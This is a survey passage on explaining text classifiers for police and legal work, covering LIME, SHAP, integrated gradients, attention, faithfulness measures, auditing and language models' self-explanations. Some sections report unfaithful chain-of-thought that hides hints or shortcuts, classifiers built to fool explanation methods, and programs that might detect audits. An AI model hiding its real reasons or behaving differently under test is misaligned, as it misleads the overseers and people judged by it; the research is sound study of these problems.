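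Exact Shapley values take too much computation for all but the shortest texts, since a message of 20 different words has over a million subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly as texts grow. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approximation, fits a linear model to sampled versions of the text, as LIME does, but weights those versions so that the results approximate Shapley values. Reports on speed conflict. Salih and colleagues call LIME much faster than SHAP, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds LIME slower than versions of SHAP built for particular kinds of model, and less stable on artificial data.

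Recent projects process the values further before displaying the results. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a standard way to run SHAP on a classifier that sorts requests to an AI system into safe and unsafe. The software masks groups of tokens, the fragments into which language models split words, and records how the probability of "unsafe" changes. It then adds up the token values for each word and marks every word whose total is above a threshold. The developers choose the threshold that best reproduces a set of words already labelled as unsafe, so the marked words depend on those labels as well as on the classifier.

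A plot can display words incorrectly even when their scores are right. Zia and Malik ran SHAP and LIME on classifiers of offensive posts in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, and found that the usual plotting software printed words backwards or broke them into separate letters. When they used text recognition to read 200 plotted words in each language, it misread 82 to 98 per cent of the characters. In July 2026, a reader of such a plot could have seen correct scores attached to unreadable words. A newer version of the plotting software fixes the default display for Arabic and Persian, but many installed systems do not have it yet.

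### Integrated gradients

Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and a gradient measures how fast the output changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute, but they can miss a decisive feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 instead of 0 only because of the input.

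Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives the correct answer of 1. The results for all inputs add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. Software usually sums the results for the numbers that represent a word to get one figure per word.

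For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every number is zero. No real text corresponds to this baseline, so it is hard to explain in ordinary words what the text is being compared with. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that the formula multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects which features look important, and a feature equal to its baseline value always gets a score of zero.

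Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path were usually enough to keep the error to at most 5 per cent. This takes far less computation than thousands of runs, but it requires access to the model's internals. A defence expert who can only submit texts to a vendor's program can therefore use LIME or Kernel SHAP but not integrated gradients. Gradient methods are also unsuited to the structure of some systems. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) rejects them because its network processes each document in two parts, and standard tools would mix up the gradients of the two. The system instead combines keywords, LIME and SHAP, and a small language model turns the results into sentences for a human reviewer. The developers have not yet measured how accurate those sentences are.

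Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are applied correctly. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input with value 1, because it remains the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective, and they acknowledge that integrated gradients do not reveal interactions between features or the network's logic.

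### Attention weights

Many language networks contain attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text as a weighted average. The weights in each average add up to 1. The network already calculates these weights, so displaying them as a heat map of important words requires no extra computation.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights identify the words responsible for a prediction. They trained recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, on tasks that included judging film reviews and recognising diagnoses in hospital records. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletions. For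 a simpler network that averaged the words without mixing neighbouring ones, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that left the prediction unchanged. In one negative review, the network's attention fell mainly on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the prediction. When they moved the attention to "was", the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. In their view, the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

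Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's test had separated the attention weights from the network that learned to produce them. They added that film reviews average 179 tokens, which leaves enormous freedom to find other weights that give the same result. They also fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the networks. This barely reduced performance on two sets of news articles, so those tasks were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains predictions. They then trained complete networks to predict like the originals while attending to different words. The attention weights of these rival networks differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave both sets of weights to a simple model that handles each word separately, and measured its performance with the F1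 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms. For film reviews, the model scored 0.91 with the original weights and 0.70 with the rival weights, but on a task about types of anaemia it did equally well with both.

They concluded that attention can provide an explanation but not the only possible one. They also accepted Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates weakly with other measures of importance, which matters more to a complainant who wants to know which words raised her score. Removing a word that receives heavy attention can make little difference to the prediction, partly because a recurrent network has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each position. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want to know which input words mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients.

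The dispute continues, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered it unlikely to end soon. Current language models have many attention layers, so a map from one layer describes only a small part of the calculation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies two methods that have become standard for these models. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers together and accounts for the information that each position carries forward unchanged. Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through attention and the rest of the network, keeping the total constant at each layer. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) combines attention with other methods and considers its use justified when the aim is to reflect the network's architecture, which is seldom the aim of a judge or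 complainant.

### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the text that would have led to a different result. Mahoney and colleagues describe a method by Martens and Provost (2014) that searches for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a document's predicted class. For a linear model, a program can easily find this set by removing the words with the largest contributions one at a time until the class changes.

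With a threshold of 0.5, the message with "kill" and "tonight" counts as a threat because it scores 0.67. Removing either word changes the class, since the message scores 0.45 without "tonight" and 0.25 without "kill". An explanation that names just one of the words is therefore true and as short as possible, so whoever writes it can choose between "because of the word 'kill'" and the much more innocent-sounding "because of the word 'tonight'". The result also depends on the threshold, because at 0.4 removing "tonight" would not change the class.

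Counterfactual edits come closest of these methods to the kind of explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. They also account for combinations of words, because the program runs the whole model on each edited text. But they do not measure how much the remaining words contributed, and a search that only deletes words cannot show that adding "not" would have changed the prediction.

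The search takes far more computation if no small edit changes the prediction. A report with 300 different words has 300 possible single deletions, 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million sets of three. Programs therefore take shortcuts and may miss the smallest edit. *Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2023) mentions one study that trained a second program by trial and error to find short deletions that change a neural network's prediction.

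### Rationales in legal document review

*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a classifier could find rationales in 688,294 documents from a finished lawsuit. For each of the 41,739 responsive documents, the reviewing lawyer had recorded the text that justified the label. The researchers kept 23,791 of these rationales, all 10 to 250 words long and found word for word in the document.

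One logistic regression model was trained on whole documents, and another on the lawyers' rationales and random passages from non-responsive documents. Both models then scored overlapping snippets of each responsive document. With 50-word snippets, the top-scoring snippet overlapped with the lawyer's rationale in 48 per cent of documents for the model trained on rationales and 44 per cent for the model trained on whole documents. At least one of the top five snippets overlapped with the rationale in 79 and 75 per cent of documents, respectively. A document had 39 snippets on average and a typical rationale touched about four of them, so a randomly chosen snippet would have overlapped with the rationale about one time in ten.

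In 2019, Mahoney and colleagues used the same documents to compare three ways of choosing a snippet with the model trained on whole documents. They required a larger overlap with the lawyer's rationale. Scoring each snippet by itself found the rationale at the first attempt in 35 per cent of responsive documents. Removing each snippet and measuring how far the document's score fell found it in 34 per cent. Adding up the contributions of the model's 100 most heavily weighted words found it in only 18 per cent, but this was a weak test of word weights because the full model had 20,000 words. Removal works less well in documents with several relevant passages, because the remaining passages keep the score high.

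The method also found relevant documents that the classifier had missed. Mahoney and colleagues looked for discussions of manatee protection in the published emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One email chain scored 35 out of 100, below the threshold of 50. A passage in it about boat races in manatee habitat scored 87 by itself, and the rest of the chain scored 3. The one relevant message was part of a long exchange about administrative matters, which lowered the chain's overall score.

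Lawyers seldom have time to mark rationales, so the 2023 study used documents from three other legal matters without marked rationales. The researchers used a model trained on whole documents to select high-scoring snippets, then trained a new model on those snippets. To compare them, they removed the snippets that each model selected and measured how far the document's score fell. In one matter, the average fall was 0.70 for the new model and 0.47 for the original. In another, the averages were 0.52 and 0.34. In the third, where the original model was least accurate, both averaged 0.31.

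However, the new model also removed more text. In the matter with the largest falls in score, it removed an average of 190 words per document, compared with 94 for the old model, and Mahoney and colleagues concede that this accounts for part of the difference. The earlier studies also measured something else, namely whether the software chose the passage that a lawyer would choose, while a fall in the score measures whether the passage affected the classifier. This change matters because a snippet can meet either criterion without meeting the other.

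## How can anyone tell whether a feature explanation is true of the classifier?

Researchers call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing the two. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction about reoffending and an explanation of it. They argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

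### Why looking is not enough

Suppose a classifier rates a robbery report as probably false because the report is short, but the explanation shown on screen highlights "I don't remember his face". A detective may find this explanation persuasive even though the phrase had no effect on the rating.

An explanation can also look odd and still be faithful. González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, applied SHAP to a neural network that sorted posts about COVID-19 into true and false news. The network had an F1 score of 98.4 per cent on its own test data, but SHAP showed that it relied heavily on place names and on the placeholder for web addresses, which no fact-checker would give as reasons. The researchers removed the web addresses, replaced names with categories such as "person" or "location",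 and retrained the network. Performance on data from other sources rose by an average of 66 per cent across three datasets, with little loss on the original data. This improvement is what one would expect if the explanation was faithful.

Someone has to run the model to test whether an explanation is faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the more sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

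### Three measures

*ERASER* (2019), a set of test collections for rationales, introduced two measures computed by rerunning the classifier on part of the text. In the formulas, f(x) is the score of the predicted class for text x, and R is the set of words that the explanation marks.

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Suppose a neural network gives "Pay up or I burn your house" a threat score of 0.90, and an explanation marks "burn" and "house". Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the marked words are kept. They score 0.75 alone, so sufficiency is 0.15. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the marked words are removed. The remaining text, "Pay up or I your", scores 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. A good explanation has low sufficiency, despite the name, because the marked words should nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness,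 because the score should fall sharply without them. If a rival explanation marked "pay" and "up", and those words scored 0.20 alone while the rest scored 0.85, its sufficiency would be 0.70 and its comprehensiveness 0.05, which is worse on both measures. Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so a published figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the earlier classifier gave 0.9 to any text with "kill" or "murder". If a message contains both words and the explanation marks only "kill", sufficiency is 0, which is perfect, because "kill" alone still scores 0.9. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because "murder" keeps the score at 0.9 when "kill" is removed.

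*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proposed a third measure, for explanations that give each feature a number:

Infidelity = average of [ φ · I − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here φ is the list of numbers in the explanation and I is a change to the input. If the change removes words, φ · I is the sum of those words' numbers, which is how far the score should fall according to the explanation. Infidelity is the average squared difference between that and the actual fall, so lower is better.

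An explanation's infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator makes to the text. For the network where "burn" and "house" had Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.3, removing "burn" lowers the score by 0.6, removing "house" lowers it by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 0.7. If the evaluator removes one word at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.04, while an explanation that assigns the words 0.6 and 0.5 has the best possible infidelity, 0. If the evaluator removes both words together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and the other explanation has 0.16. The paper that introduced infidelity showed that many existing methods minimise it, each for a different kind of change.

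### Texts with words missing

On text, all three measures usually share LIME's weakness, because they rely on scores for broken sentences such as "Pay up or I your". The score may have fallen from 0.90 to 0.30 partly because the network reacts unpredictably to text unlike its training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, gave the example of a model that learned from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation method that replaces the word with a blank marker. The marker never occurred in training, so the model's score for it depends on the model's random starting values and settings. Yet every explanation compares the real word with that marker. They proposed adding copies of the training texts with most words removed at random, so that the model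 learns how to treat gaps. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. Developers can use this remedy, but it produces a new classifier and does not test one that a police force already uses. They also found that, with equal computing time, LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently find better-scoring sets of words than a random search did.

A developer can also exploit the flaw. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the comprehensiveness of one film-review classifier's explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing its predictions or explanations for ordinary reviews. With the same manipulation, randomly chosen words scored higher than every real explanation method they tried had scored without it. A high score from a vendor's own tests is therefore weak evidence.

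Researchers still use these measures because they have no better ones. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), for example, applies both deletion measures to legal texts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem, including for the reasons language models write for their own answers.

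### Choosing a measure

The measures can contradict one another even with perfect scores for every fragment. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this using a model with four features and three explanations of the same prediction. The table shows the results, rescaled so that the model's scores lie between 0 and 1.

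| Top two features in the explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Each explanation does best on one measure. One perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but the two features it lists preserve almost none of the score on their own.

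Shanklin and colleagues do not think any single measure is the right one. Highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and a measure can test only a definite claim. They therefore argue that whoever chooses a measure must specify which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results of many comparisons. That person must also justify these choices by the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

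American credit law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either reason in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

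For the woman whose robbery report contains an interpreter's mistake, a test of the explanation should compare the classifier's output on the original report with its output on versions that each correct a single phrase. A high average score on tests that delete text at random would not be a good substitute.

### Different methods and different runs

Someone who distrusts one explanation might compute a second by another method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network that sorted news sentences by topic, the study compared the 11 words that each method ranked most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten held the same position in both lists. Matching positions is a strict test, though, and two closely related gradient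 methods shared 61 per cent of their top words ignoring order. Disagreement was milder on data with only seven features.

Explanation methods can disagree in ways that their different units do not explain. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 accepted that numbers from different methods are not comparable. They still expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, in what order and in which direction, and 21 had often found that they did not. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. When the researchers later showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or offered no way to decide.

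*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models so that explanation methods agree on them more often. That spares users some confusion, but methods that delete words can agree and still share the same error.

The same method can also give different explanations of the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran SHAP on a credit refusal that the model had predicted with high confidence, and the explanations varied substantially. Some of the variation came from SHAP's random sampling, and some from retraining the model. The two sources call for different responses, because sampling noise is an error in the explanation, whereas retrained models may work differently from each other. In that case, both explanations can be faithful. Newer ways of estimating Shapley values made the estimated values more consistent, but the ranking of the features remained about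 as unstable as with plain random sampling.

Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested showing users how well LIME's linear model fits, so that a poor fit would warn them of a poor explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that grouping numerical features into different ranges changed LIME's explanations but left the quality of the fit almost constant. A police force that monitored only the fit would not have noticed the change.

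### What a list of numbers cannot reveal

More computing time reduces sampling noise, but some limits are mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. First, the numbers assigned to the features add up to the difference between the model's score and a baseline. Second, if the model only sums separate effects, each feature gets the number it would get alone.

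Suppose two models score a message only by its number of exclamation marks. Both give 0.1 to a message with none and 0.5 to a message with three. The first model gives 0.3 for two marks and 0.7 for four, while the second gives 0.7 for two and 0.3 for four. If the explanation's feature values must add up to the difference between a message's score and the score for a message with no marks, the exclamation marks in the three-mark message get a value of 0.4 under both models. Someone who sees only that value cannot tell whether removing one mark would lower or raise the score.

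Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this happens with any sufficiently flexible class of models, which includes neural networks of moderate size. For anyone who uses the numbers to decide between two ways in which the model might respond to a small change,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. In the worst case, a person who recognises 90 per cent of the models that respond one way also mislabels at least 90 per cent of those that respond the other way. The theorem does not show that every real explanation is worthless, but in experiments on tables and images SHAP and integrated gradients also came close to guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME, did better on some tables but not on images. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and it requires features with more than a few possible values. Word counts and a neural network's internal numbers qualify, but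 a record of whether a word is present does not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and running the model many times to answer it.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later showed that when a group of features is correlated, separate numbers for each feature can fail even on very simple functions, while numbers for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that no complete ranking of correlated features can be both faithful and stable. In the perfectly symmetrical case, a stable ranking agrees with the model at most half the time. For example, "gun" and "shoot" always occurred together in the training messages. If retraining is equally likely to favour either word, a ranking that always puts "gun" first will be wrong for half of the models. Reporting one number for the pair avoids this problem.

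### Explanations that hide a bias

A developer may also want to mislead people deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided purely by a person's race or gender, yet LIME and SHAP gave innocent-looking explanations for them. The classifiers used tables of data about defendants, communities and borrowers, not text. On the data about defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every person in the test set. The deception was less effective against SHAP, but an irrelevant feature still ranked first instead of race for 84 per cent of them. The deception worked because both methods rely on altered inputs that are easy to tell apart from real cases.

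Researchers have since proposed defences, among them *SHLIME* (2025). A simpler check is to compare the classifiers' scores for defendants of different races, without using explanations. The classifiers still discriminated against real people, so this comparison would have revealed the bias that the explanations concealed.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should avoid these problems by using models that people can read. A separate explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. If the explanation is wrong 10 per cent of the time, users do not know which cases those are. It may also match the model's predictions while using different features. When the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the American risk score,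 with a linear model that included race, it concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries for each person. If clerks mistyped 1 per cent of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain a mistake.

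This argument is strongest for tables in which each column already has a clear meaning, such as age. A single word in a police report has no such fixed meaning, and the document-review model used 20,000 words, too many for anyone to take in. Developers can sometimes turn text into a few meaningful features first. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, which used records that included free-text repair tickets, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. But a mistake in extracting those features does not show in the weights.

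Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share Rudin's distrust of explanations computed afterwards, which they call "insincere-by-design". They accept, however, that a readable model is sometimes less accurate, and they want lawmakers to face that trade-off openly. Jacovi and Goldberg add that claims of readability also need testing, since researchers had once described attention weights as inherently interpretable. They also reject Rudin's all-or-nothing standard because, they argue, every explanation simplifies. They would instead ask for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough. It is sensible for a police force to try a short readable model first and to accept a neural network only if it is clearly more accurate on the force's own reports.

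### What an independent examiner can check

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows why people can rarely check explanations by pooling the ones they have received with the decisions. It treats an explanation like LIME's as a simple rule that should match the classifier for all cases close to the one explained. To test the rule, an examiner needs other cases in that neighbourhood. With many features, neighbourhoods are often so small that hardly any two cases share one. If a neighbourhood covered one robbery report in a million, an examiner would need millions of reports to find a few neighbours. The result does not cover Shapley values, and it assumes the examiner cannot choose which texts to submit. The paper concludes that only an examiner with more access to the model can verify explanations in such settings.

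*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for examiners who can query a model directly. In its experiments, explanations greatly reduced the average number of queries needed for an audit. But it does not establish what happens when the explanations are incorrect, which is the case that matters if the examiner does not trust the developer.

| Access | What an examiner can check | What remains uncertain |
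|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and their explanations | Whether scores differ between groups of people | Whether the explanations are faithful |
| Freedom to run the program on any text | Whether realistic edits change the score as the explanation implies, and whether repeated explanations agree | Whether the program treats test texts differently from real ones |
| The program's code and the model's parameters | Whether hidden code detects tests, and what gradient methods or readable weights show | Whether the same training data could have produced a different model |
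| The training data as well | Which words are proxies, and how far explanations change after retraining | Whether the original labels were correct |

An examiner who can run the program should rewrite whole sentences instead of deleting words, because fluent text is closer to the training data and harder to recognise as a test if the program was built to deceive examiners. The examiner also has to confirm that this version of the program scored the disputed report.

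Vendors often treat their code and parameters as trade secrets. Checks that need this information are then impossible unless a court or regulator can demand it, as under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

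## Are the reasons that language models write for their own labels more reliable?

A large language model can label a text and write its reasons in the same reply, so nobody has to run LIME or calculate Shapley values. An officer can also read these reasons more easily than a list of word weights. But the written reasons, called self-explanations, can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. They don't assign numbers to words, so researchers have had to find other ways to test them.

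### From instructions to a label

To classify a text with a language model, a person gives the model instructions, called a prompt, that define the classes and the form of the answer, followed by the text. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) used this method to look for signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in narratives by Boston police officers. In one of their prompts, they defined a vulnerability, such as homelessness, and asked the model to write at most two sentences of notes before giving a label of positive, inconclusive or negative. The notes had to quote the narrative and match the quotations to the definition.

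A language model produces its reasons and its label by the same process, adding one token at a time according to what is likely to follow the text so far. Reasons written before the label become part of the input for the label and can influence it, while reasons written afterward cannot. Even reasons written first may leave out what mattered, because the model still has the whole narrative as input when it produces the label.

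In the linear threat classifier, the program adds the weight of 1.8 for "kill" directly to the total. A language model's written reasons have no such link to its label. A model might write that a robbery report is doubtful because the times are inconsistent, yet give the same label to a version with consistent times. Its explanation would still read like a sound argument, because the model learned to write from text full of arguments.

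A stated level of confidence has the same weakness. Rafe and Das (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that when a language model writes how sure it is, the number is generated text, not a measured probability. They tested a different kind of model, Jev, on police narratives of Texas road crashes. Jev writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. Its probabilities also needed correcting, and adjusting them using human labels reduced the error by a factor of 3.3.

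Another approach is to use the written explanation as the classifier. In *It's 2025*, Baker (2025) had one language model write a classification rule in plain language and another apply it to each case. Baker then showed the first model some of the mistakes, and it revised the rule until the results stopped improving. Three such rules, combined by vote, were more accurate than decision trees, logistic regression and other readable methods on five of six datasets, all of them tables rather than texts. A reader can see the whole rule, but it explains the labels only if the model that applies it follows it. Relins and colleagues instructed a model not to count alcohol as evidence of substance misuse, but it followed this instruction inconsistently and sometimes cited drinking as its reason for a label.

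### Planted hints

In one test, researchers give a model a question with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the working acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on how the working is graded. A different grading method lowered the rate for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from 81.0 to 71.9 per cent and raised the rate for GPT-OSS-120B from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent.

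Police files contain unintended hints that could influence a model's label. If an officer has written "known to us" beside the name of someone who reported a robbery, a model could base its label on that remark and then cite details of the robbery as its reason.

The test works only on models that hints can sway, and newer models are less easily swayed. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues differently each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether the first of two statements is more detailed, and yes again when asked whether the second is. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Penalizing a model during training for mentioning shortcuts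 in its written reasoning can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to keep using them without mentioning them.

### Edits that should change the label

A model can also explain its label by rewriting the text so that the label would change. Search programs produce counterfactual edits like this too, but here the model proposes the edit itself. Anyone who can run the model can check the result by submitting the edited text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such explanations unreliable. It stresses that the check must be done in a new conversation, because the original answer could otherwise bias the new one.

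*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often the edits that models proposed to change their own labels actually changed them. The rate was 12 percentage points higher for each doubling of model size, after controlling for dataset, model family and prompt style. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as reasons, without being longer or broader than smaller models' edits.

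Police forces that cannot send their records to an outside company may have to use smaller models, whose reasons for their labels may be less reliable. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) had to analyse British police logs in a secure environment with a single graphics card, which limited the study to models of about 12 billion parameters.

### Predicting the model's next answer

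The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Its premise is that someone who reads a faithful explanation should be able to predict the model's answers to similar cases. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees that answer and predicts what the first will decide about another real patient, who differs in at most two features. It predicts once with the explanation and once without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this test from forward simulation, where the predictor guesses the answer being explained. Forward simulation is easier to pass because the wording of an explanation often reveals the answer.

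If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and a₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

gain = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent has a gain of 0.30, because the explanations eliminated 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains between 11 and 37 per cent. The cases came from real datasets, so the test avoided the broken sentences that weaken most measures based on deleting words.

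Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, which suggests that they contain some information that an unrelated model lacks. But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 models, where it was largest, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements. Most of the benefit therefore came from content that another model could have supplied without access to the model it was explaining.

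Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the next answer wrong. The smallest models had the highest rates. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Gains were lowest on these moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent on diabetes.

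Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. A detective reading one report cannot tell whether its explanation is one of the misleading ones. Human readers may also benefit less from these explanations than software does. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

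Results are worse for behaviour that does not fit a short list of features. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined unusual behaviour and mistakes by two Qwen models on open-ended requests. On average, the Qwen models' explanations did not help any of five predictor models. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves made their explanations more specific but often wrong, which helped weak predictors and misled strong ones. The medical descriptions that Mayne and colleagues used listed about a dozen features, so an explanation could hardly avoid naming one of them. A police narrative has no such list, even if the set of labels is just as short, so gains on tabular data may overstate how useful explanations would be for police reports.

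### Written reasons compared with word weights

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares a language model's reasons with the words that a linear classifier relies on. DeepSeek-R1 labelled about 100,000 texts and explained each label. Patil trained logistic regression on the same tasks and multiplied each word's weight by its value in the text to find up to five words that most supported the predicted class and up to five that most contradicted it. The table shows how many of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's reasons.

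| Texts | Supporting words, label right | Supporting words, label wrong | Contradicting words, label right | Contradicting words, label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of things (WikiOntology) | 52% | 30% | 12% | 21% |
| News items (AG News) | 53% | 47% | 15% | 25% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 28% | 21% | 13% | 20% |

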